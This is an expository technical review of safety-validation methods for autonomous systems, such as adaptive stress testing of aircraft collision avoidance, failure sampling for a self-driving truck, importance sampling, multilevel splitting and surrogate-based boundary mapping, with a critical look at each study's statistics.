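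The likelihoods that AST returns are useful for ranking similar runs, but they don't give the chance of a near miss. Lee and colleagues report 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for the altitude-crossing encounter. This number is a probability density, the product of one density for each second, so its size depends on the units and on the length of the encounter.

### Failures in one system but not in the other

Before replacing TCAS, the FAA also wanted to know whether ACAS X would fail anywhere that TCAS succeeded. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, in *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, extended the search to this question. It runs two simulators side by side with the same seeds, one with each system, and maximises

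$$F_1 - F_2 + \sum_t \bigl(\log p_t^{(1)} + \log p_t^{(2)}\bigr)$$

Here *F* is *R_E* if that simulator's run ends in a near miss and −*d* otherwise. The score is highest when the first system has a near miss, the second keeps the aircraft far apart, and both flights are likely.

The comparison is exact only until the two systems give different instructions. After that, the aircraft are in different positions, and the same seed can produce different pilot behaviour in each simulator. The score also keeps rising with separation after the second system has avoided the near miss. If *d* is in feet, an extra 10 feet raises the score as much as a 22,000-fold increase in probability, so the search may return a case much less likely than the most likely one in which the systems' outcomes differ.

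Lee and colleagues ran this search from 2,700 starting positions in each direction, with 3,000 iterations per start, and kept the ten best runs from each.

| Near miss with | Safe with | Near misses in 27,000 runs kept | Starting positions they came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X | TCAS | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS | ACAS X | 39 | 22 |

The researchers find it reassuring that the search found 39% more failures peculiar to TCAS than to ACAS X, since random sampling also favours ACAS X. Counting starting positions is better than counting failures, because several runs from the same start can be nearly identical. The starting positions split 10 to 22, and a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 5% of the time if neither system were worse. Both counts also depend on how easily the search finds each system's weaknesses, so the 6 million random encounters are much better evidence about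 which system is safer.

The search was more useful for showing how the weaknesses of ACAS X and TCAS differ. ACAS X tends to alert later than TCAS. This avoids unnecessary alerts but leaves less time to respond when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. In one example, both aircraft were moving vertically towards each other at more than 70 feet per second, and neither could level off in time.

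TCAS had trouble with late reversals. In one nearly head-on encounter, it gave its first instructions just as the aircraft crossed in altitude, so following the instructions brought the aircraft closer together. TCAS then reversed the instructions, but the aircraft crossed again before the pilots reacted, and a third crossing ended in a near miss. This resembles the car with delayed steering. ACAS X gave its instructions slightly earlier and did not reverse them.

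These findings became part of the evidence for certifying ACAS X, which the standards organisation RTCA accepted in September 2018. Katz and colleagues describe the rest of the evidence as a mixture of large random simulations, formal analysis and flight tests, including 279 scripted encounters with real aircraft during development.

### Flight plans, ferries and ships

AST has since spread to other systems, and Katz and colleagues list large language models among them. Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, tested software that turns a list of waypoints into a flight path. A failure was a turn whose stated length disagreed with its geometry. In 5,000 runs each, AST found 4,394 failures, the cross-entropy method (which gradually shifts its sampling towards failures) found 24, and random sampling found 5. These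 totals overstate AST's advantage, because after about 500 runs it mostly produced variations on failures it already had, many of them caused by two nearly identical waypoints in a row. The gap was also smaller for the first failure, which AST found at run 61 and random sampling at run 128. A count of distinct faults would be a fairer comparison.

Vatle, Eriksen and Mengshoel, in *Green Urban Mobility with Autonomous Electric Ferries*, tested the collision avoidance of a small passenger ferry in Trondheim, Norway. The ferry changes its speed but not its course. At first, most of the failures were other boats ramming the ferry while it stood still, so they then counted only collisions in which the ferry was moving. The search then caused failures in 4,035 of 50,000 runs when it controlled random seeds and 4,493 when it controlled the other boat directly, so hiding the simulator's state reduced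 the number of failures only slightly. A "collision" meant entering a safety zone that extends more than 20 metres around the other boat. Many of the encounters were still implausible, with a boat turning sharply into the ferry's path at the last moment.

*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* deals with this by letting the other ships choose new waypoints only occasionally and requiring each waypoint to bring them closer to their destination. An earlier version of the method, with one such ship, found near-collisions but no collisions. The new version controls several ships and uses a neural network with memory, which helps when the simulator reveals only part of its state.

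### Why a likely failure is not a severity boundary

AST returns a sequence of events that ends in the system failing. This is often more useful than a severity boundary to the engineers who have to fix the system, but it doesn't show which conditions are safe.

An unsuccessful search shows even less. The search found no near miss from 82 of the 100 two-aircraft starts, and Lee and colleagues can't tell whether none was possible or the search missed one. By contrast, 299 random runs without a failure support a claim about the failure rate, because the tester knows how those runs were drawn from the assumed conditions. A search concentrates its runs where failure seems more likely, so the same calculation doesn't apply, however many runs it makes.

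The result also depends on the probabilities the tester assumed. In the three-step example, suppose the other pilot descends steeply in 2% of steps instead of 1%, and gently in 9% instead of 10%. The most likely near miss is then a single steep descent in the second or third step, with a probability of 1.6%, more than twice that of two late gentle descents. If these new probabilities are the correct ones, engineers who used the first set would start by fixing a less likely failure.

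### Running a search inside each severity level

A tester can combine the two methods by choosing a stressor and running a separate search at each severity level. In the three-step example, the stressor could be our pilot's reaction delay. With no delay, our aircraft starts descending one step after the other aircraft does. With a two-step delay, it can't respond before they pass. Because the example has only 27 sequences, we can calculate the total risk exactly.

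| Reaction delay | Most likely near miss | Its probability | Total probability of a near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Level, level, down 200 | 0.79% | 1.0% |
| One step | Level, down 100, down 100 | 0.89% | 3.2% |
| Two steps | Any two descents of 100 feet | 0.89% for each order | 5.7% |

The total risk rises more than fivefold, while the probability of the most likely near miss hardly changes. If the criterion is a near-miss probability of at most 1%, all three levels fail, though a tester who looked only at the most likely near miss would pass them. The first level fails by a small fraction of a percentage point.

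The search can therefore show that a level fails, but not that it passes. If a single failure sequence has a probability above 1%, the total failure probability must be above 1%, and the tester can stop there. Otherwise, the level still needs its 299 fresh random runs, which can't include runs from the search. Adding the search doesn't weaken the 5% guarantee, because it only gives a bad level another way to fail.

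This shortcut works only for disturbances with discrete values. The disturbances in the aircraft simulations are continuous, so no single sequence has a probability that the tester can compare with 1%. Failing a level whenever the search finds any failure would be a poor substitute, because the boundary would then depend on computing time. A longer search finds more failures, and where a failure is always possible, even the mildest level would eventually fail.

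Densities are also misleading when the stressor changes the disturbances themselves. Suppose each stress level doubles the standard deviation of a sensor's noise. An error of two standard deviations is equally unusual at every level, but its density halves with each level because the bell curve is wider. Over 50 steps with one reading each, the density of an equally unusual sequence falls by a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, per level. The tester should compare levels by how many standard deviations each disturbance is from its average. Koren and colleagues use a measure of this kind, the Mahalanobis distance, in the reward for a simulated pedestrian crossing.

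The search may be most useful for explaining a boundary after the stepped test has found it. The tester takes the failure from the first failed level and replays it at milder levels to see where it no longer occurs. In the example, two late gentle descents cause a near miss when the pilot reacts one step late but not when the pilot reacts immediately, so faster reactions would prevent this failure. The single steep descent in the last step causes a near miss even with no delay, so preventing it would require an earlier warning.

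Repeating the two-aircraft search at ten stress levels, with 2,000 runs from each of 100 starting positions, would take 2 million simulations, compared with about 1,140 for the stepped test of the braking car. Searching only at the last level the system passed and the first it failed would reduce the 2 million to 400,000.

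## A commercial truck planner: random sampling against guided search

Guided search clearly beat random sampling on the ACAS X prototype. In driving research, such searches had mostly been tried on simple driving models that crash fairly often. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested the planner of a commercial self-driving truck with random sampling, AST and a newer method called diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS). Torc Robotics, which develops such trucks, helped fund the study, and three of its employees are co-authors.

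### A car cuts in front of the truck

In the simulated scenario, a car moves into the truck's lane. At every time step, the search software adds an error to the position at which the truck perceives the car. A run fails if the two vehicles collide. The planner picks a path using a ranked set of rules, then adjusts it for safety and comfort, with separate safety overrides. The search software has no access to the planner's internals. It only supplies the errors and observes the result.

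The errors come from a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation that grows with distance:

$$\sigma_x = 1 + 0.02\,x, \qquad \sigma_y = 0.2 + 0.00625\,y$$

Here *x* is the distance to the car along the road and *y* is the distance across it, both in metres. For a car 50 metres ahead and 3.5 metres to the side, the standard deviations are 2 metres along the road and 0.22 metres across it.

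Warner and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit, not as measurements of a real sensor. They argue that a truck whose sensor stays within the limit should be at least as safe as the simulated one. This monotonicity assumption ignores how long errors last. They add up log-probabilities step by step, which treats successive errors as independent, so the chance of ten in a row that are all at least one standard deviation to the left is about 1 in 100 million. A sensor with half the spread would be within the limit, but if each of its errors lasted ten steps, 2.3% of them would be that far to the left for all ten steps, and the sensor could be more dangerous than the simulated one.

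### How DiFS samples failures

AST uses reinforcement learning here, with the same kind of score as in the aircraft tests. DiFS instead trains a diffusion model, a type of neural network best known for generating images, which learns to turn random noise into realistic samples in many small steps. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, describe a loop:

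1. Draw sequences of disturbances from the assumed distribution, simulate them, and record how close each came to failure.
2. Train the model to produce sequences that come as close to failure as the tester requests.
3. Request more dangerous sequences, simulate them, and add them to the collection.
4. Retrain on the most dangerous sequences, tighten the cut-off, and repeat until it reaches failure.

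The truck study kept the most dangerous 30% of sequences in each round. Because the model learns a whole distribution, it should produce different kinds of failure in roughly the proportions in which they would occur, not only the most likely kind.

### No collisions in 2,000 random runs

| Method | Runs | Hours | Collisions | Average log-probability | Average severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
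| Random sampling | 2,000 | 26.2 | 0 | – | – |
| AST, during training | 1,000 | 8.9 | 877 | −4,506 | 153 |
| AST, after training | 300 | 5.5 | 284 | −2,870 | 165 |
| DiFS, during training | 1,000 | 13.0 | 24 | −1,496 | 125 |
| DiFS, after training | 300 | 3.9 | 9 | −1,491 | 115 |

Severity is the square of the relative speed at impact. If speeds are in metres per second, a severity of 165 corresponds to about 46 km/h and 115 to about 39 km/h.

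Warner and colleagues ran the same random tests on the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed, the gap ahead and the relative speed of the vehicle in front. IDM crashed in 40.1% of runs, though with an average severity of only 0.72, about walking pace. A commercial planner should easily beat IDM, but the result shows why a search that works on IDM might not work on better software.

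The 2,000 random runs produced no collisions, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the collision rate under this noise is below 0.15%. The planner would also pass a 1% criterion, which needs only 299 clean runs. As with ACAS X, the searches' failure rates (95% for AST and 3% for DiFS) are not estimates of how often the truck would crash.

DiFS found 33 collisions, while random sampling found none despite using more runs and more time. AST's main experiment also took 1,300 runs, but Warner and colleagues had first tried 15 combinations of settings at 300 runs each, 4,500 runs in all. Even the worst of those settings produced about nine collisions in 300 runs, so the extra runs don't change the conclusion that both searches are clearly better than random sampling at finding collisions in this scenario.

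### Which collisions AST found

AST's stated purpose is to find likely collisions, but it did this much worse than DiFS. Its average log-probability after training was about 1,380 lower. With Gaussian noise, an error of three standard deviations lowers the log-probability by 4.5 compared with no error, and only one reading in 370 is at least that far off. If the runs were of similar length, AST's typical collision therefore needed the equivalent of about 300 more errors of that size than DiFS's.

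Warner and colleagues found part of the cause. A collision required the noise to shift the car's perceived position left, but AST first pushed it right for no benefit. The average log-probability also rose a lot between training and evaluation, so longer training might have helped. They describe DiFS's collisions as about as likely as ordinary random runs. That comparison makes DiFS look somewhat better than it should, because the log-probability sum for a collision stops at impact, while the sum for a safe run includes every step.

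AST was also sensitive to its settings. With learning rates of 0.0001 and 0.0003, 96% of runs ended in a collision, but with 0.001 or 0.00005 only 3% did. Cutting the fixed penalty for a safe ending from 10,000 to 1,000 lowered the collision rate from 96% to 72% and raised the average log-probability from −5,360 to −2,124. At a learning rate of 0.001, AST's results were similar to those of DiFS, with 3% collisions and a log-probability of −1,186. A tester who chose settings by collision rate alone would have rejected that learning rate. The study gives one result per setting, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

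Warner and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA), which reduces many noise sequences to a few underlying patterns, to see what AST's collisions had in common. They sorted 300 collisions into three groups and built a typical noise sequence for each. These sequences caused collisions again in every scenario they tried. They conclude that errors along the road matter more than errors across it, because the errors along the road varied more. The opposite conclusion would also be natural, since nearly all the collisions share the sideways pattern. Replaying the sequences with only one kind of error would settle the question.

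They also asked whether the truck could have stopped. They call a collision unavoidable if preventing it would at some point have required braking harder than 7 m/s², which is more than the truck can manage. By that rule, four of DiFS's nine collisions were unavoidable and five were the planner's fault. But a truck closing on a car at 10.7 m/s must brake harder than 7 m/s² to avoid it once the gap is below about 8 metres, so any fast rear-end collision eventually counts as unavoidable, even if earlier braking would have prevented it. On average, the time to collision fell below 1.5 seconds at 2.24 seconds before impact, and the required braking passed the limit only at 0.23 seconds before impact, so an earlier response might have prevented some of the four.

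### The crosswalk experiment

AST for road vehicles began with a much simpler system. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) simulated a car approaching a crosswalk with one or two pedestrians. The car used a version of IDM that ignored anyone who had not yet stepped into the road. The search controlled the pedestrians' movements and the car's sensor errors. Koren and colleagues compared the tree search from the aircraft work with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning.

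| Pedestrians | Simulator steps, tree search | Simulator steps, reinforcement learning | Score, tree search | Score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, starting 2 m from the lane centre | 491 million | 0.8 million | −131 | −62 |
| One, starting 4 m from the lane centre | 1.85 million | 0.8 million | −38 | −1.7 |
| Two | 1,610 million | 1 million | −161 | −52 |

Reinforcement learning scored closer to zero than tree search in each scenario, which means it found a more likely collision. The step counts exaggerate its advantage because Koren and colleagues averaged the steps that tree search needed to find a collision, then multiplied by 100 to represent repeated searches. A single tree search took about 6 times as many steps as reinforcement learning in the first scenario and 16 times as many in the third, but only about 1/43 as many in the second. The neural network also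 received the pedestrians' positions, while tree search worked only with random seeds.

Koren and colleagues blame the pedestrian for the collisions in the first and third scenarios. Only the second exposed a real flaw in the car, which ignored people about to step off the kerb. They also didn't test random sampling, so the experiment doesn't show that finding failures in such a weak driving system required a guided search.

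The truck study fills that gap. It also avoids implausible behaviour by other road users, because it disturbs only what the truck perceives. IDM, previously the system under test, is now the baseline that a commercial planner should beat.

### Kinds of failure that a search misses

A search can produce many failures and still miss most of the ways a system can fail. Delecki and colleagues measured this by giving DiFS and AST the same number of simulations, with five repeats. One test used a simulated lunar lander with noisy readings, which failed if it landed outside its pad. To learn how the lander fails, they ran 2 billion random simulations, the equivalent of 520 days on one processor core. They then measured *coverage*, the share of failures from these random simulations that were similar to at least one failure the search found.

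AST made the lander miss its pad in 91% of runs but covered only 3% of the real failures. DiFS made it miss in 67% of runs and covered 88%. For an F-16 autopilot that should pull up before hitting the ground, AST covered 0.2% and DiFS 98%. AST isn't designed to find varied failures, so its low coverage doesn't mean it failed at its task. But a developer who fixed only the failures AST found would leave nearly all the others unfixed.

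DiFS-style samplers can miss failures too. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) tested a car with noisy sensors at a four-way junction. When the other vehicle approached from the south, random sampling needed 707 million runs to find 1,028 collisions, while 21% of the diffusion model's runs ended in a collision. When the other vehicle came from the west, more than half of the real collisions had no close match among the model's samples (coverage of 0.43).

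Researchers could calculate these coverage figures only because they had very large random samples to compare against. For the truck, random sampling found no collisions at all, so we can't tell what DiFS missed.

### Importance sampling

Tests that deliberately cause failures can still yield a failure rate if the tester corrects for how much more often those failures occur in the tests. This is *importance sampling*. The tester draws disturbances from a more dangerous distribution *q* instead of the real one *p*, and gives each failure a weight. Corso and colleagues write the estimate as

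$$\hat{P}_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\mathbf{1}\{x_i \text{ causes a failure}\}$$

Suppose a sensor fault occurs in 1 of every 1,000 drives, and a tester includes it in 500 of 1,000 simulated drives. If 200 of those 500 drives crash and none of the others do, each crash has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated crash rate is 200 × 0.002/1,000, or 0.04%.

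Failures that *q* makes less common can distort the estimate. If a single drive without the fault also crashed, its weight would be 0.999/0.5, or about 2, and the estimate would rise from 0.04% to 0.24%. If *q* never produces that kind of crash, the estimate leaves it out, and there is no sign of the error in the results. Corso and colleagues therefore require *q* to give every possible failure some chance, and they treat very large weights as a warning sign.

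A good *q* also takes many runs to learn. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) used the cross-entropy method to learn one for a car on a simulated highway with five others. They report 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as with random sampling. For the rarest events, 100,000 runs from the learned distribution gave a standard error of 8.9 per million, compared with 14.1 for 100,000 random runs. But learning the distribution had taken another 500,000 runs, and random sampling with all 600,000 would have had a standard error of about 4.6 per million.

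Importance sampling did better on a second system, which drove by camera. Learning took only 20,000 runs, and over the same total of 70,000 runs, importance sampling still had a lower standard error than random sampling, at 18 per million against about 39.

### Adaptive multilevel splitting

*Adaptive multilevel splitting* divides a rare failure into a series of more common events. Suppose a tester starts with 1,000 random runs and finds that the most dangerous tenth come within 8 metres of another vehicle. The tester discards the rest and replaces them with altered copies of the survivors, all of which must also come within 8 metres. If a tenth of this new set comes within 3 metres, the tester repeats the process from there. If it takes four such levels to reach a collision, the collision probability is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. In general,

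$$P(d \le 0) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P(d \le L_k \mid d \le L_{k-1})$$

where *d* is the closest distance in a run, *L₀* is infinite and the last level, *L_K*, is zero.

Like a stepped severity test, splitting moves through increasing levels of danger. It does this by selecting runs that come closer to failure, whereas a stepped test makes the disturbances stronger. Because splitting leaves the distribution of disturbances unchanged, it gives the probability of failure at only one severity level. To find a setting the system tolerates, the tester would have to repeat splitting at several severity levels.

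In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) provide the clearest comparison of splitting and random sampling on a real product, with the same number of runs for each. They tested OpenPilot, Comma AI's driver-assistance system, in simulated highway traffic with varying weather. Splitting gave more precise estimates for events rarer than about 1 in 1,000, with up to ten times less variance. Random sampling was more precise for more common events, so splitting would probably not help a tester with a 1% criterion.

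The advantage grew when Norden and colleagues trained a generative model on the failures found by splitting and used it for importance sampling. The variance was then about 100 times lower than with random sampling, even though random sampling had as many runs as both stages combined.

OpenPilot had an estimated one dangerous event per 10,000 ten-second simulations, or one per 1,250 miles. A dangerous event was any moment when the time to collision fell below 0.1 seconds. Low sun and heavy rain were the main conditions behind the failures. In one crash, the vision system correctly assigned high uncertainty to the position of the car ahead, but the planner accelerated into the car anyway. The simulator had no radar, which most cars with OpenPilot use, so the real rate may be lower.

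### When more failures give a worse estimate

In *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2024) compared both estimators with random sampling on a highway lane change. They estimated how often a simulated car would break four traffic rules. The car misjudged or missed other vehicles in ways modelled on a real laser-scanner detector.

| Rule | 100,000 random runs | 250 random runs | Learned importance sampling | Splitting |
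|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 0.91% | 1.2% | 0.0007% | 0.88% |
| Don't brake unnecessarily | 0.20% | 0 | 8 × 10⁻²⁰ % | 0.15% |
| Keep traffic flowing | 0.36% | 0 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ % | 0.47% |
| Don't outpace the left lane | 0.005% | 0 | 0 | 0.035% |

Importance sampling gave badly wrong estimates. For the traffic-flow rule, it produced more and more violations as it learned, while its estimate of their probability fell. Innes and Ramamoorthy suggest that it had concentrated its samples on a few very unlikely violations rather than the common ones. AST also came to produce frequent but unlikely collisions with the truck, so correcting their frequency with weights might give a similarly misleading rate.

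Splitting's estimates were close for the first three rules but about seven times too high for the one violated least often. The methods also had different simulation budgets, since importance sampling used 2,500 runs for learning and splitting re-simulated parts of many runs beyond its initial 250. With 2,500 runs, random sampling would have found about 23, 5 and 9 violations of the first three rules, enough for rough estimates without any search.

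### The missing comparison with stepped tests

None of these studies includes a stepped severity test, and Leonhard and colleagues didn't compare their tool's two modes, so none shows how stepping compares with random sampling or guided search on an equal budget. The run counts for the braking car come from calculations for a system with a known risk curve.

The truck scenario would suit such a comparison. A random run took 47 seconds on average, so 299 runs at one noise level would take just under four hours. With the 2,000 runs that random sampling used, a tester could have covered six levels, such as 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 times the specified noise. If the truck passed at every level up to 3 times the specified noise and failed at 4 times, the developer would learn that its collision risk at 3 times the specified noise is at most 1%. With fewer runs at the specified noise itself, the upper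 limit on the risk there would be 1% instead of 0.15%.

Warner and colleagues suggest rescaling the noise while AST and DiFS train, to control how quickly the two methods converge. The same scaling factor could define the severity levels of a stepped test.

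## A robot arm: mapping the limit in several dimensions at once

A stepped test of the truck's sensor noise needs only a handful of settings because it varies one stressor. With ten levels per stressor, one stressor gives ten settings, two give a hundred, and six give a million. At 299 runs per setting, six stressors would require 299 million simulations.

Each added stressor also adds a dimension to the boundary. With one stressor the boundary is a point, with two it is a line, as for the braking car's delay and noise, and with three it is a surface. With six it is a five-dimensional surface, which can't be drawn. Raising all six stressors together avoids the large count but, as with two, finds only one point on the boundary.

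A tester can conclude little from one such point. Suppose each stressor runs from 0 to 1, and the system is safe as long as the six add up to at most 1. A tester who raises them together reaches the boundary when each is at 1/6. If raising a stressor never makes the system safer, every setting with all six below 1/6 is also safe, but those settings make up only 1.5% of the safe region. With two stressors, the same method would show that half of the safe region is safe.

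### Two stages of sampling

*ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) varied eight parameters at once for a simulated robot arm. The arm, a Franka Panda with a two-finger gripper, follows a conventional scripted program and has 15 seconds to pick up an object and set it down within 3 centimetres of a target. The parameters are the object's friction, mass, size, shape, starting position and off-centre weight, the error in the arm's joint angles, and the number of obstacles. A run fails if the gripper misses or drops the object, the arm hits something else, or time runs out.

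Even ten levels of each of the five continuous parameters would make 100,000 settings. Kim's runs averaged about 1.6 seconds, so 299 runs at each setting would take a year and a half.

Kim instead started with 10,000 runs spread over the whole space by *Latin hypercube sampling*, which cuts each continuous range into as many slices as there are runs and uses every slice once. The software then divided each continuous range into ten bins, calculated the success rate in each, and kept the part of the range where the rate was between 30% and 70%. Kim made another 10,000 runs with every continuous variable inside its narrowed range. Kim also made 10,000 broad runs with a second arm, a UR5e with a suction gripper.

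| Runs | Number | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franka, whole space | 10,000 | 6,668 | 66.7% |
| Franka, near the estimated boundary | 10,000 | 3,615 | 36.2% |
| UR5e, whole space | 10,000 | 2,568 | 25.7% |

The two arms' rates are not directly comparable, because the UR5e runs left out friction, size, shape and off-centre weight.

The second stage's 64% success rate doesn't show that the software found the zone between success and failure, although Kim takes it as confirmation. A mixture of very easy and very hard settings could give the same average. Only 31.1% of the second-stage runs fell in the zone where the success rate is between 30% and 70%. Kim calls this a moderate improvement, but also says that uniform sampling of the same box should put about 40% there.

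One likely cause is that each bin averages over all the other parameters. A friction bin with 50% success may contain light objects that the arm nearly always lifts and heavy ones it nearly always drops, with few in between. Kim also reserved 30% of the second-stage runs for slippery, heavy objects, with friction below 0.3 and mass of at least 0.5 kg. The formula Kim later fitted to the results predicts at most 31% success anywhere in that range, so most of those runs were probably too hard to be near the boundary.

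### From runs to a risk formula

*Logistic regression* turns a list of passes and failures into a smooth curve of risk. With one stressor *x*, it models the probability of failure *p* as

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\,x$$

and chooses the *a* and *b* that make the observed results most probable. The left side can take any value, while *p* always stays between 0 and 1.

Suppose *x* is the joint error in hundredths of a radian, and the fit gives *a* = −6 and *b* = 2. The predicted failure rate is then 1.8% at *x* = 1, 12% at *x* = 2 and 50% at *x* = 3. To find where the failure rate reaches 1%, the tester puts *p* = 0.01 on the left, which gives −4.6, and solves to get *x* = 0.70. This is less than a quarter of the severity at which the arm fails half the time.

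The 1% point depends heavily on the assumed curve. A bell-curve formula like the one used for the braking car can match the logistic curve at *x* = 2, 3 and 4 but reaches 1% at *x* = 1.03, where the logistic curve is at 1.9%. The tester can't determine which curve is right from runs near the 50% point. Sampling where success is between 30% and 70% therefore helps to locate the 50% boundary but is a poor way to find a limit for a 1% criterion.

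For the Franka arm, Kim fitted the probability of success to friction *μ* and mass *m* in kilograms:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{success})}{1-P(\text{success})} = -1.469 + 3.691\,\mu - 0.419\,m - 1.400\,\mu m$$

The last term makes extra friction less helpful for heavy objects. Setting the left side to zero gives the friction at which the arm succeeds half the time:

$$\mu^*(m) = \frac{1.469 + 0.419\,m}{3.691 - 1.400\,m}$$

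Kim also fitted a risk model to all eight parameters and measured it by its AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The model scored 0.754 with the first-stage runs and 0.780 with the runs from both stages.

This is weak evidence that the focused sampling helped, because the second model also had twice as much data. Kim lists a score for 20,000 evenly spread runs, but it is the same 0.754 that the first 10,000 produced, and the score for a third strategy is only an estimate. AUC also measures only how well a model ranks runs by risk. If the model halved every risk estimate, its AUC would stay the same, but any limit based on those estimates would be too generous.

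### Operating limits at a coin toss

Kim proposes that users run the Franka arm only with friction above 0.49, objects lighter than 0.94 kg and joint errors below 0.01 radians. The friction and joint-error limits are the points where success crosses 50%, but Kim's test for deployment requires at least 92% success and no collisions. The table shows the values the fitted formula gives for 50% and 92% success.

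| Object's mass | Friction needed for 50% success | Friction needed for 92% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 kg | 0.43 | 1.11 |
| 0.2 kg | 0.46 | 1.17 |
| 0.5 kg | 0.56 | Above the tested range |
| 1.0 kg | 0.82 | Above the tested range |

The tested friction range ends at 1.2, so by this formula the arm reaches 92% success only with high-friction objects lighter than about 250 grams, and it never reaches 99%. The formula averages over the other parameters. The arm would presumably do better with no obstacles and accurate joints, but Kim gives no limits for that case. For a 1 kg object, Kim's text puts 50% success at a friction of 0.62, but the formula predicts 39% there.

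The mass limit is even looser. Success crosses 50% at 0.42 kg, with a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.75 kg. The 0.94 kg limit is the start of a range in which both arms succeed less than 40% of the time. At a friction of 0.49 and a mass of 0.94 kg, which just meets both limits, the formula predicts that the arm fails two times out of three.

A single success rate also combines harmless failures with dangerous ones. Below a friction of about 0.77, the most common failure was usually running out of time. Above it, the most common was a collision, and about 1,000 of the roughly 2,100 collisions happened there. Kim suggests that a firmer grip raises the risk of hitting obstacles. Following the advice to increase friction may therefore reduce total failures without reducing collisions. A safety limit would need a fit to the collisions alone.

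The map also applies only to the scripted program. Kim ran seven learned robot-control models on 68 fixed scenarios. In the main results, all seven failed every scenario, so there was no boundary between success and failure to map. The abstract, however, lists a 30.9% success rate for one of them. Another model had succeeded 97.65% of the time on a benchmark in a different simulator.

### Where an underwater vehicle changes its behaviour

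Some conditions, such as an obstacle's position, can't be ranked from mild to harsh. *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley, 2019) describes a tool from Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory that looks for performance boundaries, the idea from Mullins's dissertation. The simulated vehicle has to visit waypoints, avoid obstacles and reach a recovery point before its fuel runs out. In one example, moving an obstacle by 0.01 on the map's scale determines whether the vehicle collides or safely abandons its mission.

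The tool uses the runs so far to build a *surrogate model*, a statistical approximation of the simulator that takes less compute to run. It then chooses new scenarios where the surrogate predicts very mixed outcomes and there are few earlier runs. At the end, it groups the runs by outcome and returns pairs of neighbouring scenarios that ended differently. An engineer can replay both scenarios in a pair and see which decision changed. The pairs help with debugging, but they don't give an operator a limit to follow.

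The tool was designed for simulations that give the same result every time. To test the effect of randomness, Mullins and colleagues varied five parameters over 40,000 scenarios and ran each scenario ten times. The vehicle's estimate of its own position drifts, and its sonar can't detect the no-go areas, so it sometimes enters one by mistake. The boundaries were thin lines with no drift, but at a drift of 1 metre per second the tool labelled the entire test space as boundary. On an artificial test function, the guided search did no better than an evenly spread sample once the boundary was blurred widely enough.

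Grouping runs by continuous measures, such as the distance to a waypoint, gave steadier boundaries than grouping them by pass or fail. These boundaries stayed in place even when the vehicle drifted so much that it consistently missed its target. They mark where the vehicle's decision changes, so they can't show where it stops being safe.

### Surrogate models in driving tests

Tu, Suo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Scalable Coverage-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, used a surrogate to divide the settings of a driving scenario into pass, fail and unknown. Their surrogate is a *Gaussian process*, which predicts the result at an untested setting from nearby results and attaches an uncertainty that grows with distance from them. A test passes if the car stays at least 1 metre from everyone else. The software always runs the setting with the highest value of

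$$0.5\,s - |\hat{d} - 1|$$

where *d̂* is the predicted closest distance in metres and *s* is its uncertainty. A setting with a prediction of 1.1 metres and an uncertainty of 0.2 scores 0. One with a prediction of 1.5 and an uncertainty of 1.4 scores 0.2, so it goes first, although its prediction is further from the limit. One at 4 metres with an uncertainty of 0.4 scores −2.8 and can wait.

Tu and colleagues tested a motion planner in ten scenarios, such as merging and cutting in, with five parameters and 1,000 runs in each. The surrogate method correctly identified 58.9% of the failing settings, compared with 25.0% for a grid. Of the settings it labelled as passes, 5.9% failed, compared with 18.9% for the grid. The grid did badly because 1,000 runs allow only about four values for each of the five parameters. With one or two parameters, it did about as well as the surrogate method.

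This is a clear gain in efficiency, but a car at a random setting in the approved region would still fail about 6% of the time. The surrogate's confidence had to reach only 70% for a setting to be approved. A tester can raise that threshold, but doing so enlarges the unknown region. The true error may also be higher, because Tu and colleagues scored every method against values interpolated between the points of a fine grid, which would miss any failure narrower than the grid's spacing.

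A surrogate can also replace some of the simulations. One of the comparison methods in *SimFusion* (2026) uses the surrogate's pass-or-fail prediction when the whole prediction interval lies on one side of the pass mark, and runs the simulator otherwise. It bases the interval on the surrogate's average error. If the interval were the prediction plus or minus that average, and the errors followed a bell curve, about 42% of the simulator's results would fall outside it.

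### When to stop searching

A stepped test ends at the first failure, but a search in several dimensions has no natural stopping point. The simplest rule is to stop after a set number of simulations, which is the example given in *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025). This limits computing time, but the map may still be poor when the last simulation ends. *WM-Cov* (2026) proposes stopping when recent runs have added little coverage and few new kinds of failure, and the uncertainty about the failure rate is small.

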